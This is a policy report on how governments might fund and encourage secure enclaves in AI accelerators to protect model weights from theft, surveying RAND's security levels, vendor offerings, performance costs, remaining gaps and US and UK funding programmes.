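# Government incentives for secure enclaves in AI chips

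## What secure enclaves do for AI models, and what chips offer today

A secure enclave is a part of a chip that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator, administrators and operating system. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment (TEE), and they use the term "confidential computing" for running workloads inside one. Makers of ordinary processors have offered enclaves since Arm's TrustZone in 2004. AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do the heavy computation for AI, gained them only in 2023, when Nvidia shipped the feature in its H100.

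Enclaves matter to AI policy mainly because they protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The enclaves in today's accelerators make copying harder, but they have gaps, and it is uncertain how fast vendors will close them on their own. Governments could try to speed up the work with direct funding, academic grants or commercial incentives such as tax relief, purchase commitments and conditions on market access.

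### Why weights need protection while in use

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of the threat of weight theft. Training a frontier model takes computing power, data and a great deal of algorithmic research, but the resulting weights fit in a few terabytes. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A thief therefore avoids almost the whole expense and can use the model without monitoring or restrictions. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

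Ordinary encryption protects a model's weights on a disk and on a network cable, but not during computation, because a chip can only multiply numbers that it can read. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, is still too slow for large AI models. The weights therefore sit unencrypted in working memory. On a normal server, that memory is readable by the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one server among several customers), the cloud provider's administrative tools, and any intruder who takes over one of these.

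When a model runs in a secure enclave, its owner doesn't have to trust the operating system or other software outside the enclave. The chip blocks their access to the enclave's memory and switches off the debugging functions that would let an outsider watch the computation.

### One protected run, step by step

The design in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper covers inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. It involves an owner, who trained the model, and a host, usually a cloud provider, whose machines run it.

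1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts them in cloud storage. The decryption key stays on a key server.
2. A program on the host starts the enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it. The host handles the files but cannot read them.
3. The chip computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the software it has loaded, from the boot code upwards, and signs them with a key rooted in its hardware. The signed document also carries a temporary public key, whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
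4. The enclave sends this document to the key server over an encrypted channel. The server checks that the signature is genuine and that the hashes match code the owner has approved.
5. If both checks succeed, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host relays the message without being able to open it.
6. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory and runs the model. The user's prompt can arrive under the same protection, and only the model's answer leaves.

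Steps 3 and 4 are called remote attestation. The chip provides signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running, and the owner checks this evidence before releasing any secret.

Attestation establishes which code is running, but not that the code is safe. A program with a bug that leaks weights will pass the check if the owner approved it. The paper therefore calls for source code that every party can audit, and for reproducible builds, which let each party compile the program for itself and compare the result with the published version.

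The location of the key server matters just as much. If the owner uses the cloud provider's standard key service, an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. Generating the key inside the enclave and keeping it there prevents this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that doing so is awkward with some current products because they lack persistent storage inside the enclave.

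### Two ways to include the accelerator

The steps above would be enough if the model ran on a CPU. But large models run on accelerators, which are separate devices, so an enclave that covers only the CPU leaves the weights exposed on the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that extend the protection to the accelerator.

The stronger design puts an enclave in the accelerator itself, with its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In the strictest version, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the CPU passes along data it cannot read. A more common version uses two enclaves. The one on the CPU decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them across. Nvidia's current systems work this way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server in which Intel's CPU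 enclave technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects the host side and Nvidia's enclave technology protects the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation evidence has been verified.

The weaker design is for accelerators that have no enclave. The CPU's enclave controls the accelerator as an attached device. Either the hardware ensures that only the enclave can reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine counts as the enclave, which puts an entire operating system inside the boundary and gives an attacker more code to probe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this design "is not airtight", because data travels unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator.

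### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes and described, for each class, a benchmark level of security that should withstand it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic access control |
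| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keys in a key management system, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, narrow software interfaces to the weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing "when available", hardware limits on outgoing data |
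| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, advanced side-channel defences |

RAND's benchmark first includes confidential computing at SL4, with three conditions. The enclave must withstand physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the enclave and never leave it, and the enclave must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's response. In 2024, RAND noted that GPU enclaves did not meet the physical attack condition and that the technology as a whole was perhaps not ready for production.

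RAND nevertheless listed confidential computing as an urgent priority for every frontier developer, because the experts it interviewed agreed on it unusually strongly. They agreed much less about defending against the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also treats an enclave as one defence among many, since SL4 requires four independent layers of security and SL5 requires eight. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so the Anthropic paper is not a fully independent endorsement.

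### What vendors sell in late 2026

Nvidia is well ahead of other chipmakers. The broadest public comparison, an early 2026 Substack post by elsiejang1 titled *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, concludes from vendors' documentation that Nvidia's GPUs appear to be the only accelerators with their own enclave. The rows for AMD, Google and Amazon below rest mainly on that post and are current as of early 2026. Newer evidence on Nvidia comes from Asad and Grunseid and from *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), which reports tests of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A dash means that none of these sources covers the point.

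| Vendor | Enclave native to the accelerator | Encrypted links between chips | Rack-scale support | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes, since the H100 (2023) | Yes, between GPUs from Blackwell onwards | Groups of 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs in one server; tests stop there | Speed measured by Asad and Grunseid and Yin and Wang; neither audited security |
| AMD (Instinct) | No; the GPU attaches to AMD's CPU enclave | Between CPU and GPU; between GPUs: — | No accelerator enclave to extend | Researchers have demonstrated attacks on the CPU enclave |
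| Google (TPU) | No; the TPUv7 has a root of trust and secure boot | — | No accelerator enclave to extend | — |
| Amazon (Trainium, Inferentia) | No; Amazon's Nitro system isolates the host | — | No accelerator enclave to extend | NCC Group reviewed Nitro's security claims in 2023 |
| Intel | CPU enclaves (TDX and SGX); accelerators: — | Host side of Nvidia's encrypted CPU–GPU link | — | — |
| Arm, IBM | CPU enclaves; accelerators: — | — | — | — |

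Several table entries need qualification. AMD's approach uses an industry protocol, TDISP, to encrypt and authenticate the connection between the CPU's enclave and the GPU. This fixes the main weakness Pattern Labs and Anthropic saw in the bridged design, but the GPU still has no enclave of its own, so the protection depends entirely on the CPU's enclave. Amazon can check that approved software is running before it decrypts weights. This check helps protect the host but does not encrypt the memory of Amazon's Trainium chips. The CPU products in the Intel, Arm and IBM rows appear in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a buyer's guide that repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof" against physical access. RAND's 2024 report contradicts that claim for GPUs.

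Cloud companies also rent out chips made by others. Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with Nvidia H100s, as *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes, and Amazon's customers can combine Nitro with Nvidia's enclaves. A developer can therefore buy protected inference today if it stays on Nvidia hardware. But many developers use other chips too, and a model that runs on several kinds of chip is only as safe as the least protected of them. Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025.

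Even for Nvidia, published accounts differ on whether GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there. Yin and Wang, citing an earlier analysis of the architecture, write that the memory is unencrypted and protected by access controls, and elsiejang1 describes the H100 in the same way. Yin and Wang's account is more credible. They measured GPU memory running at 91 per cent of normal speed and computation at 99.8 per cent, which fits a design that does not encrypt memory, while Asad and Grunseid assumed the security properties and measured only the overhead.

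### What protection costs in speed

Secure enclaves now slow AI models so little that lost speed no longer explains why a developer would go without them, at least for inference. In a June 2026 paper, Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on a single server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel CPUs, once with protection on and once with it off, using the same disks and GPUs both times. With well-configured software, protection reduced inference throughput by about 1 to 3 per cent. Their main test model, MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13 per cent.

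Software as shipped did much worse, with losses of 30 to 40 per cent, because each instruction that the CPU submits to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel. This raises the time per submission from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. vLLM, a common serving program, makes some 185 submissions for every step of text generation on a small model, which adds 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Bundling the submissions removes nearly all of this delay. The slowdown from encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It slows collective operations, on which training depends heavily, by about 10 per cent regardless of the software. Losses also depend on the workload. MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14 per cent when it produced answers of 256 tokens and about 1 per cent at 2,048 tokens.

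A month earlier, Yin and Wang had reported losses of 13 to 27 per cent on Nvidia's newer B300. The two results are less far apart than they look, because Yin and Wang used default software settings, and changing one setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss in their main test. Loading a large model into the enclave took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they had rewritten. They also found that the loss grows as GPUs get faster, because everything speeds up except the protected link to the CPU. The same software lost about 10 per cent on a slower Blackwell card and about 26 per cent on the B300. Large losses could therefore return on future chips unless vendors improve that link.

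Both papers warrant some caution. Their authors work for confidential computing companies (Confidential.ai and Phala), most of Yin and Wang's headline figures come from single runs, and neither team measured traffic between servers.

### What is still missing

*Resistance to physical tampering.* A cloud provider's staff, or a government with power over them, can open the server. Access controls on GPU memory stop hostile software but do little against someone who can tap the memory directly. RAND requires physical protection at SL4. Researchers have published physical attacks on enclaves, though this doesn't establish how much such attacks would help a state steal weights.

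*Protection against side channels.* A side-channel attack infers secrets from by-products of computation, such as timing, power use or memory access patterns. Nvidia limits some of these attacks by switching off fine-grained timers and profiling tools when protection is on. On the H100, according to elsiejang1, some control data are still transferred unencrypted, and the timing of memory transfers could leak information. RAND's SL5 benchmark goes much further, with injected noise, deliberate delays and a constant time for every inference.

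*Enclaves that span whole clusters.* Developers train frontier models on thousands of accelerators, but published tests of enclaves have covered groups of at most eight. Nvidia builds racks, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, in which 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs operate as one machine, and the Blackwell tests don't show how well an enclave would work across one. Protecting traffic between servers is harder still. Even within a single server, a customer can verify the GPUs but not the routing tables of the switch that connects them, or the program that sets those tables. Yin and Wang found that customers must still trust the host for this part, although an enclave is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

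A single Nvidia server already produces two sets of attestation evidence, one from Intel's hardware and one from Nvidia's. A developer with four kinds of accelerator would need a key server that can read the evidence from all of them and apply one standard to it. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides no such standard. NIST last revised its confidential computing documents in February 2023, five months before the first GPU enclave shipped, and by early 2026 none of its reports in that series covered accelerators.

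Public incentives would have to pay for these four features, and RAND thought in 2024 that the hardest defences might take around five years to develop. At an industry workshop in October 2025, elsiejang1 learned that Nvidia had begun its research six years earlier because one customer asked for it, and a Google representative said that Google might add enclaves to its TPU roadmap if demand grew. These remarks are second-hand, but they suggest that vendors respond to buyers, and a government can be a buyer as well as a funder.

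Economists distinguish push incentives, which support research or development whether or not a product results, from pull incentives, such as prizes or guaranteed purchases, which reward a vendor only for a result.

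## The case for direct public funding

Direct public funding, in which a government pays a company, laboratory or university to develop something, is the simplest push incentive. Supporters argue that companies bear only part of the damage when someone steals a model, so they spend less on security than the public interest requires. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, makes this case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay in a collection of policy proposals from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

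### Why companies may spend too little

Nevo gives two reasons for direct public funding. The first is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the business that causes it. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model and saves it for a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. The second is competition. A company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't.

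As evidence, Nevo cites what leading developers had promised. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 doesn't stop crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may do more than it has publicly promised, though, and both may have changed their policies since he wrote. He also expects attackers to adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who must evaluate a tool and get approval before installing it on critical systems.

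These arguments concern AI developers, but chip vendors build the enclaves. A vendor such as Nvidia or AMD loses little when someone steals a customer's model. Vendors build the features that customers pay for, so if developers ask for too little security, vendors will supply too little. A subsidy to vendors can produce stronger enclaves, but a developer that gains nothing from a stronger enclave still has no reason to switch it on.

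The strength of the competition argument also depends on the feature. A well-configured Nvidia enclave slows inference so little that using one would hardly put a company at a disadvantage. RAND's SL5 defences could slow it much more, because they include deliberate delays, and a company that adopted them when its competitors did not would be selling a slower product.

### Paying now for an option

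Nevo proposes that the US government pay now to develop the tools that SL5 requires and decide later whether anyone must use them. Agencies could apply the tools to models they receive from companies, companies could adopt them voluntarily, or a future government could require them. He argues that the programme wouldn't slow AI development, because nobody has to use the tools immediately, and that without it the country would be years away from protecting its models if national security suddenly depended on them. He wants the White House to coordinate the work over two to three years, but thinks each measure is worth taking on its own.

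Having this option ready before a crisis is worth more for hardware than for software, because developers can often patch software quickly. A vendor can't cheaply add anything to a chip after tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a government that waited for a crisis would also have to wait for new chips. This also limits what research funding can achieve, since a laboratory prototype is no help in an emergency if the chips in data centres lack the feature.

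Nevo makes four proposals that bear on enclaves. The first concerns two kinds of technology that the government already has. Anti-tamper technology detects or resists attempts to open a device, and emission controls limit the signals that leak from it. Nevo wants public money to make both faster and cheaper to build into standard hardware. Agencies would license or release what they hold, and small companies would receive awards to adapt it. This is the most direct route to the physical protection that GPU enclaves lack. However, Nevo acknowledges that the government has withheld some of this technology because it is sensitive. Once a vendor sells protected chips around the world, a foreign intelligence service can buy one and take it apart.

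Secrecy would also make such a chip harder to trust, because customers need to inspect the design and code they rely on. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Tim Fist and two colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cite the National Security Agency's Clipper chip as a bad precedent. It was supposed to be a security device, but it had a built-in back door that let officials read private data.

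Nevo proposes that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, work with AI and chip companies on defences that don't exist yet. These include components and clusters that resist physical and side-channel attacks, and better enclaves and attestation. He asks the agencies to reach at least technology readiness level (TRL) 5, and preferably higher, on a scale that runs from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a technology proven in operation. At level 5, a component works in realistic conditions, but a vendor still has to fit it into a chip, verify the whole design and pay for tape-out, so Nevo's minimum would leave industry with much of the expense.

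He also proposes public testbeds where specialists would try to break into AI hardware and extract secrets through side channels. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would maintain them. Vendors and buyers would both learn from the results, since the published tests of Nvidia's Blackwell enclave covered only speed.

Finally, the Defense or Energy Department would build small secure facilities that run models but don't train them. Engineers would use these to test individual SL5 components. The government could also run sensitive work there, or move in a model found after training to need protection. Such a facility would partly solve the adoption problem, because its operator would be a customer for chips that meet the standard. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of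 dollars. He puts no price on the hardware research, so it is hard to judge whether the option is worth funding.

### How public money could reach a chip

CNAS also recommends direct funding, but for a wider class of "hardware-enabled mechanisms" that includes location checks and limits on how a buyer can use a chip. It argues that research on these mechanisms would also help protect model weights, because much of the threat is the same. For enclaves, it singles out extending them from single chips to clusters and adding tamper protection. CNAS sees public research as complementing vendors' own work, and as best suited to high-risk projects and to using the intelligence agencies' knowledge of hardware attacks.

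This division of labour makes sense because Nvidia, the leading vendor, doesn't lack cash. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) notes that it is the world's most valuable company. A subsidy for work that Nvidia would have done anyway has no additionality, the economists' term for research or products that exist only because of public support. Additionality is probably higher where the government supplies something vendors can't easily get themselves, such as classified knowledge, a neutral laboratory or cooperation between competitors.

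Four funding methods are available, and they suit different gaps.

| Method | Who pays | Who keeps the intellectual property | Missing feature it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development contract | Government, for all or most of the work | Usually the contractor, with a licence for the government | Tamper resistance, side-channel defences |
| Cost-shared consortium | Government and member companies | Members, under rules they agree | Enclaves that span clusters, common attestation |
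| Small-business award | Government, with matching money for the largest awards | Usually the small business, with a licence for the government | Tamper sensors, testing tools, attestation software |
| Shared testbed | Government | The vendor keeps its design | Evidence on physical and side-channel attacks |

The entries on intellectual property follow American practice. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 normally lets a contractor keep the patent on an invention it makes with federal money and gives the government a free licence to use the invention. Prototype agreements under a separate defence law give the two sides more room to negotiate.

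Large chipmakers accept development contracts. In 2021, for example, DARPA chose Intel as a partner for research on homomorphic encryption. The American project closest to an AI enclave is GUARD, described in the Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025). GUARD's engineers plan to pair proven security technology with Nvidia's commercial GPUs, stop attackers from extracting critical information, and reduce side-channel leaks during startup. The project is for edge computing, which uses compact machines outside data centres, so its results will protect frontier models only if Nvidia adopts them in its data-centre products.

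Consortia suit problems that no vendor can solve alone, such as getting competitors to agree on a common format for attestation evidence. The Belgian chip research centre imec shows that industry will eventually pay for shared work. Government provided all of imec's funding when it began in 1984, and by 2024 industry supplied 75 per cent of its budget, according to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). But that change took 40 years, far longer than AI developers can wait for better enclaves.

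The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme requires large federal research agencies to set aside 3.2 per cent of the research money they spend outside government for small businesses. A sister programme for joint projects with research institutions takes another 0.45 per cent. Both lapsed for six months until a new law in April 2026 extended them to September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The law also allows awards of up to $30 million to help companies turn prototypes into products, if they raise an equal sum from private investors or other federal programmes. Nvidia and AMD are far too large to qualify, but smaller companies can use the awards to develop parts and tools around the accelerator, such as a tamper-sensing enclosure. A large vendor must still choose to adopt them.

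### Which American funds are still open

In December 2024, CNAS named five public bodies or programmes that could fund or coordinate this work, but their circumstances have changed a great deal since then.

| Body or programme | Role that CNAS proposed | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) | A dedicated programme, perhaps a "grand challenge" | Has legal authority and access to money, but no detailed plan |
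| DARPA | High-risk early research | Active, partly in secret |
| Microelectronics Commons (Defense Department) | Early prototypes | Regional hubs in place |
| National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program | Tamper-proof casing for chips | One of three $100 million awards terminated, two undecided in July |
| NIST | Coordinating research beyond the leading chip companies | 64 internal measurement projects continue |

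The NSTC has changed most. Congress created it as a partnership with industry for chip research and prototyping. CNAS wanted Natcast, the non-profit that ran it, to call for proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms. In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled Natcast's $7.4 billion award, arguing that the previous administration had set up the non-profit illegally. Natcast closed the next month. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Commerce issued a new charter in April 2026 and plans to run the centre itself. By May, however, Commerce officials had not engaged the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the NSF, all of which are to be members. GAO put the loss at $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of planning.

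Most of the $11 billion that Congress appropriated for chip research under the CHIPS Act of 2022 remains. Commerce cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of it, and GAO counted only $507 million in spending. The department now makes awards mainly through a single solicitation, which is open until September 2029 to proposals for at least $10 million. Researchers could propose an enclave project, since the solicitation lists AI among its areas of interest.

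The terms of an award may put off the companies best able to do the work. Commerce may ask for shares, royalties or licences to a company's intellectual property in return for funding. A start-up might accept this, but a vendor with Nvidia's resources has little reason to. Two former Commerce officials told Zhang they expected the department to favour product development over exploratory research. That could help a vendor with a nearly finished enclave, but would probably put research on side channels at a disadvantage.

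So far the Department of Commerce has chosen other priorities. GAO counted three awards worth $900 million between September 2025 and mid-2026, for chipmaking light sources, new materials and silicon-carbide chips, as well as about $2 billion in preliminary awards for quantum computing. In July 2026 the department signed letters of intent for another $874 million, mainly for optical links, memory and packaging. A further $389 million for power chips followed in October, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*.

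These sums add up to about $4.2 billion. Judging by the published descriptions, only one project is mainly about security. OBSIDIA Semiconductors is to receive up to $34 million, less than 1 per cent of the total, to detect counterfeit or malicious components. That would help secure the supply chain, but it wouldn't hide weights from the operator of a machine. The letters of intent are not final, because Commerce must still review each project. It has completed some awards, including one of up to $38 million to Diraq, a quantum computing company, which it announced in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

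DARPA may be doing more, but outsiders can't tell. Its top-secret Bordeaux programme combines cyber security, AI models and AI hardware, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *March briefings set for top-secret program blending cyber security and artificial intelligence* (2026). The solicitation allows DARPA to sign prototype agreements or make no award. Secrecy may be unavoidable when the subject is state-level attacks, but vendors outside the programme can't use its results. DARPA and the NSF also run *AI Forge* (2026), which aims to make AI more reliable, understandable and secure for national security work. Those aims are broad enough to include enclaves, but no money is committed to them.

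The US Congress created the $3.5 billion Secure Enclave programme to give the Defense Department and intelligence agencies a secure supply of advanced chips. Despite its name, the programme is unrelated to trusted execution environments and should not count as public funding for them.

### What Britain is funding

The British government has been more explicit about protecting weights, though the sums are much smaller. In January 2026 it invited evidence for a joint research programme of its technology department (DSIT), the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists eight possible research areas:

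1. controlled data flows between systems with different levels of trust
2. secure start-up and attestation across AI clusters
3. controls on copying weights, and checks that a system is running the approved ones
4. confidential computing with better resistance to side channels and stronger assurance
5. cryptography that reduces the exposure of models and data
6. monitoring of the fast links between accelerators, servers and storage
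7. system-wide records that help detect and investigate a break-in
8. defences against users who extract a model or its data through its answers

Areas 2, 3 and 4 cover much of what today's accelerator enclaves lack, although the list doesn't specifically include resistance to physical tampering. The call offered no money. The government planned to use the replies to set research priorities and design early pilots to evaluate different approaches in a controlled environment. It also asked who would buy stronger security and how much investment the threat justified, so it evidently didn't assume there would be demand.

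The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body hosted by the Linux Foundation, replied that the main customers were organisations with valuable weights or highly sensitive data, including those in defence, health care and the public sector. It didn't estimate how much they would spend. It also asked for research on attestation reports that work across AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia hardware. The consortium promotes confidential computing, so its view of demand isn't neutral. This research is still a good fit for public money, because every buyer would benefit from a common format and no single vendor has much reason to pay for one.

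In June 2026, the UK government announced an £18 million Hardware Security R&D Programme, which will bring government, industry and universities together to turn research into commercial products. The money has not been awarded, and it makes up less than 2 per cent of the £1.1 billion in the wider AI hardware plan. The plan's description of the programme lists memory security as one of its subjects but doesn't mention enclaves.

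The emphasis on memory reflects earlier British investment in CHERI, a processor technology that blocks common attacks on software bugs. The government's Digital Security by Design programme supported CHERI from 2019 to 2025. In November 2025, public bodies committed up to £21 million more to CHERI products, according to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*. Identity Week's *£21m backing for technology which stops cyber attackers in their tracks* reports that about £15 million of this went to three chip companies and £6.1 million to software and tools. CHERI can't replace an enclave because it doesn't hide data from a machine's operator, but it could make the code inside one safer, which attestation can't do. But if most of the £18 million goes to CHERI, physical tampering will remain as much of a problem as before.

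Britain also has the beginnings of a public testbed in the Scaling Inference Lab, which lets companies try new AI hardware on real workloads. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is putting £50 million into this area, and the June plan adds at least £20 million for the lab. The lab's stated purpose is to test performance and help companies integrate their chips into full systems. With a team of hardware attackers, it could also test enclaves as Nevo proposes, so that smaller vendors could find weaknesses before tape-out, while they can still afford to fix them.

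## The case for academic research grants

An academic research grant pays a university team to study a problem and usually leaves the team free to publish its findings. Like a development contract, it is a push incentive, but the recipient has no product to sell. Although universities are badly placed to put an enclave into a commercial chip, they are better placed than vendors to attack enclaves and publish the results. They can also prove that designs are sound, release designs that anyone can inspect, and train the engineers whom vendors later hire.

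### What universities add

A buyer can't tell whether an enclave is secure by using it, because one that leaks secrets runs a model just as well as one that doesn't. Someone has to attack it to find out, and a vendor has little reason to publicise flaws in its own product. Academics have done much of this work on CPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) cites twelve studies since 2022 that found flaws in AMD's and Intel's CPU enclaves. Google's engineers wrote two of them, so large buyers do some testing of their own.

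Formal verification goes further than testing by proving mathematically that a design meets a stated requirement. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) noted that researchers had produced such proofs for complex software, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), and that chipmakers had used similar methods for decades. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) still called verifying all the hardware that AI uses an ambitious goal. A proof also holds only under its assumptions. If those assumptions leave out power use, an attacker who measures it may defeat a design proved secure against hostile software.

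Open designs help both kinds of work because outsiders can look for flaws before a design is sent for manufacturing. The 2020 report predicted that open-source enclave designs would speed up the analysis of vendors' security claims.

### Recommendations since 2018

The 2018 report suggested that secure hardware might spread more easily in AI than it had in general computing, because AI was moving to specialised chips. It proposed a reference model for secure AI hardware, which engineers could build on and vendors could eventually adopt. It left open how an enclave would work for AI, and whether policy could encourage people to use secure processors that cost more. It also asked whether governments or charities could pay bounties for flaws in AI products when vendors would not.

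*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* recommended that industry and academia jointly develop security features for AI accelerators. At the time, enclaves existed only on general-purpose hardware. The report saw cost as an obstacle because each new accelerator design would need new investment in its enclave, and a vendor that replaces its designs quickly or makes few chips has fewer chips over which to spread that cost. Many accelerator makers were also much smaller than Intel or Nvidia.

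By 2024 Nvidia was selling an AI accelerator with a secure enclave, and attention moved to whether the enclave worked. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), a catalogue written partly for research funders, noted the lack of independent testing of such enclaves and listed tamper-resistant hardware as a separate open problem.

### What researchers have tested since

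Several of the tests since then have measured speed. In July 2026, for example, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* reported that protection increased response times on one H100 by about 21 per cent for a small model and 27 to 30 per cent for a larger one. These figures help buyers plan capacity but don't show whether the enclave keeps data confidential.

Gu and colleagues examined the security of the enclave in Nvidia's H100. Six of them work at IBM Research and two at Ohio State University, and NSF partly funded the Ohio State researchers. They intercepted traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip, added monitoring code to Nvidia's published drivers, and compared the results with the company's patents. They found that the enclave encrypted most bulk data but left some control data and timing exposed, and they reported the flaws to Nvidia.

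Gu and colleagues spent much of their effort working out how Nvidia's product operates. Nvidia publishes overviews but leaves the roles of several security processors largely undocumented, and most of the relevant software is closed. Nvidia's engineers said in a 2023 talk that one processor handled attestation, but in the company's patents a different processor does this. The researchers could not establish which was correct. Their server also didn't support protection across several GPUs, so they tested one GPU at a time.

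Access to the hardware is another obstacle. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s with protection switched on, and that no cloud provider offered the newer B100 that way. It also reports that the B100 has encrypted memory, but published accounts of Nvidia's GPUs disagree on this point. Until Nvidia settles the matter by publishing a specification, researchers will spend grant money finding out what the company already knows.

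### A research agenda for tamper-resistant AI chips

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, set out a detailed agenda that grew from a workshop in August 2024. Their main subject is chips that help governments check compliance with AI rules, for instance by reporting their location or the amount of computation they have done. The attacker in that case may be the chip's owner. A developer protecting its weights worries instead about thieves and cloud staff, but these attackers can also get physical access to the machine, so much of the research would serve both purposes. Four parts of the agenda apply to enclaves:

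- *Testing existing enclaves against stronger attackers.* Vendors did not design today's enclaves to withstand a hostile operator who has unlimited time alone with the hardware.
- *Adapting tamper protection to AI chips.* Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so an enclosure must let heat out without giving an attacker a way in.
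- *Connecting enclaves across many GPUs.* This includes encrypting the links between chips and combining reports from many enclaves into evidence about the whole system.
- *Simplifying and verifying the security hardware.* A small, separate cryptographic module is easier to verify formally than a full enclave. Researchers could also design enclaves that don't share a cache with the rest of the chip, since shared caches are a common source of leaks.

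The tamper protection ideas are the most concrete. A mesh of fine wires around the hardware could detect drilling, or a radio signal inside the case could reveal that someone had opened it. Another method derives an encryption key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure makes the key unrecoverable. Reliability may be as hard to achieve as security, because in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a low rate of false alarms could repeatedly interrupt training.

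O'Gara and colleagues warn that researchers may need chip designers' help to test tamper protection on AI hardware. Without it, they could start with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA can show whether a security protocol or sensor circuit works, but it can't reproduce the heat and packaging of a large accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues also prefer methods that fit existing hardware, because changes to accelerator designs could take several years to reach production. That is encouraging for universities, since a laboratory can build an enclosure around a server without redesigning the GPU inside it.

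### How to pay for the work, and what funders pay now

Open grant calls suit single projects. According to the grants database Grantome, NSF gave Ohio State $469,467 for work from 2018 to 2022 on tools and defences for Intel's SGX enclaves. More recent NSF awards support work at two other universities. AI Analytics lists Arizona State University's work on isolation inside confidential virtual machines, and its *Advancing Security in TEE-Enabled Scientific Research Workflows* describes the University of Connecticut's work on continuous attestation for scientific computing.

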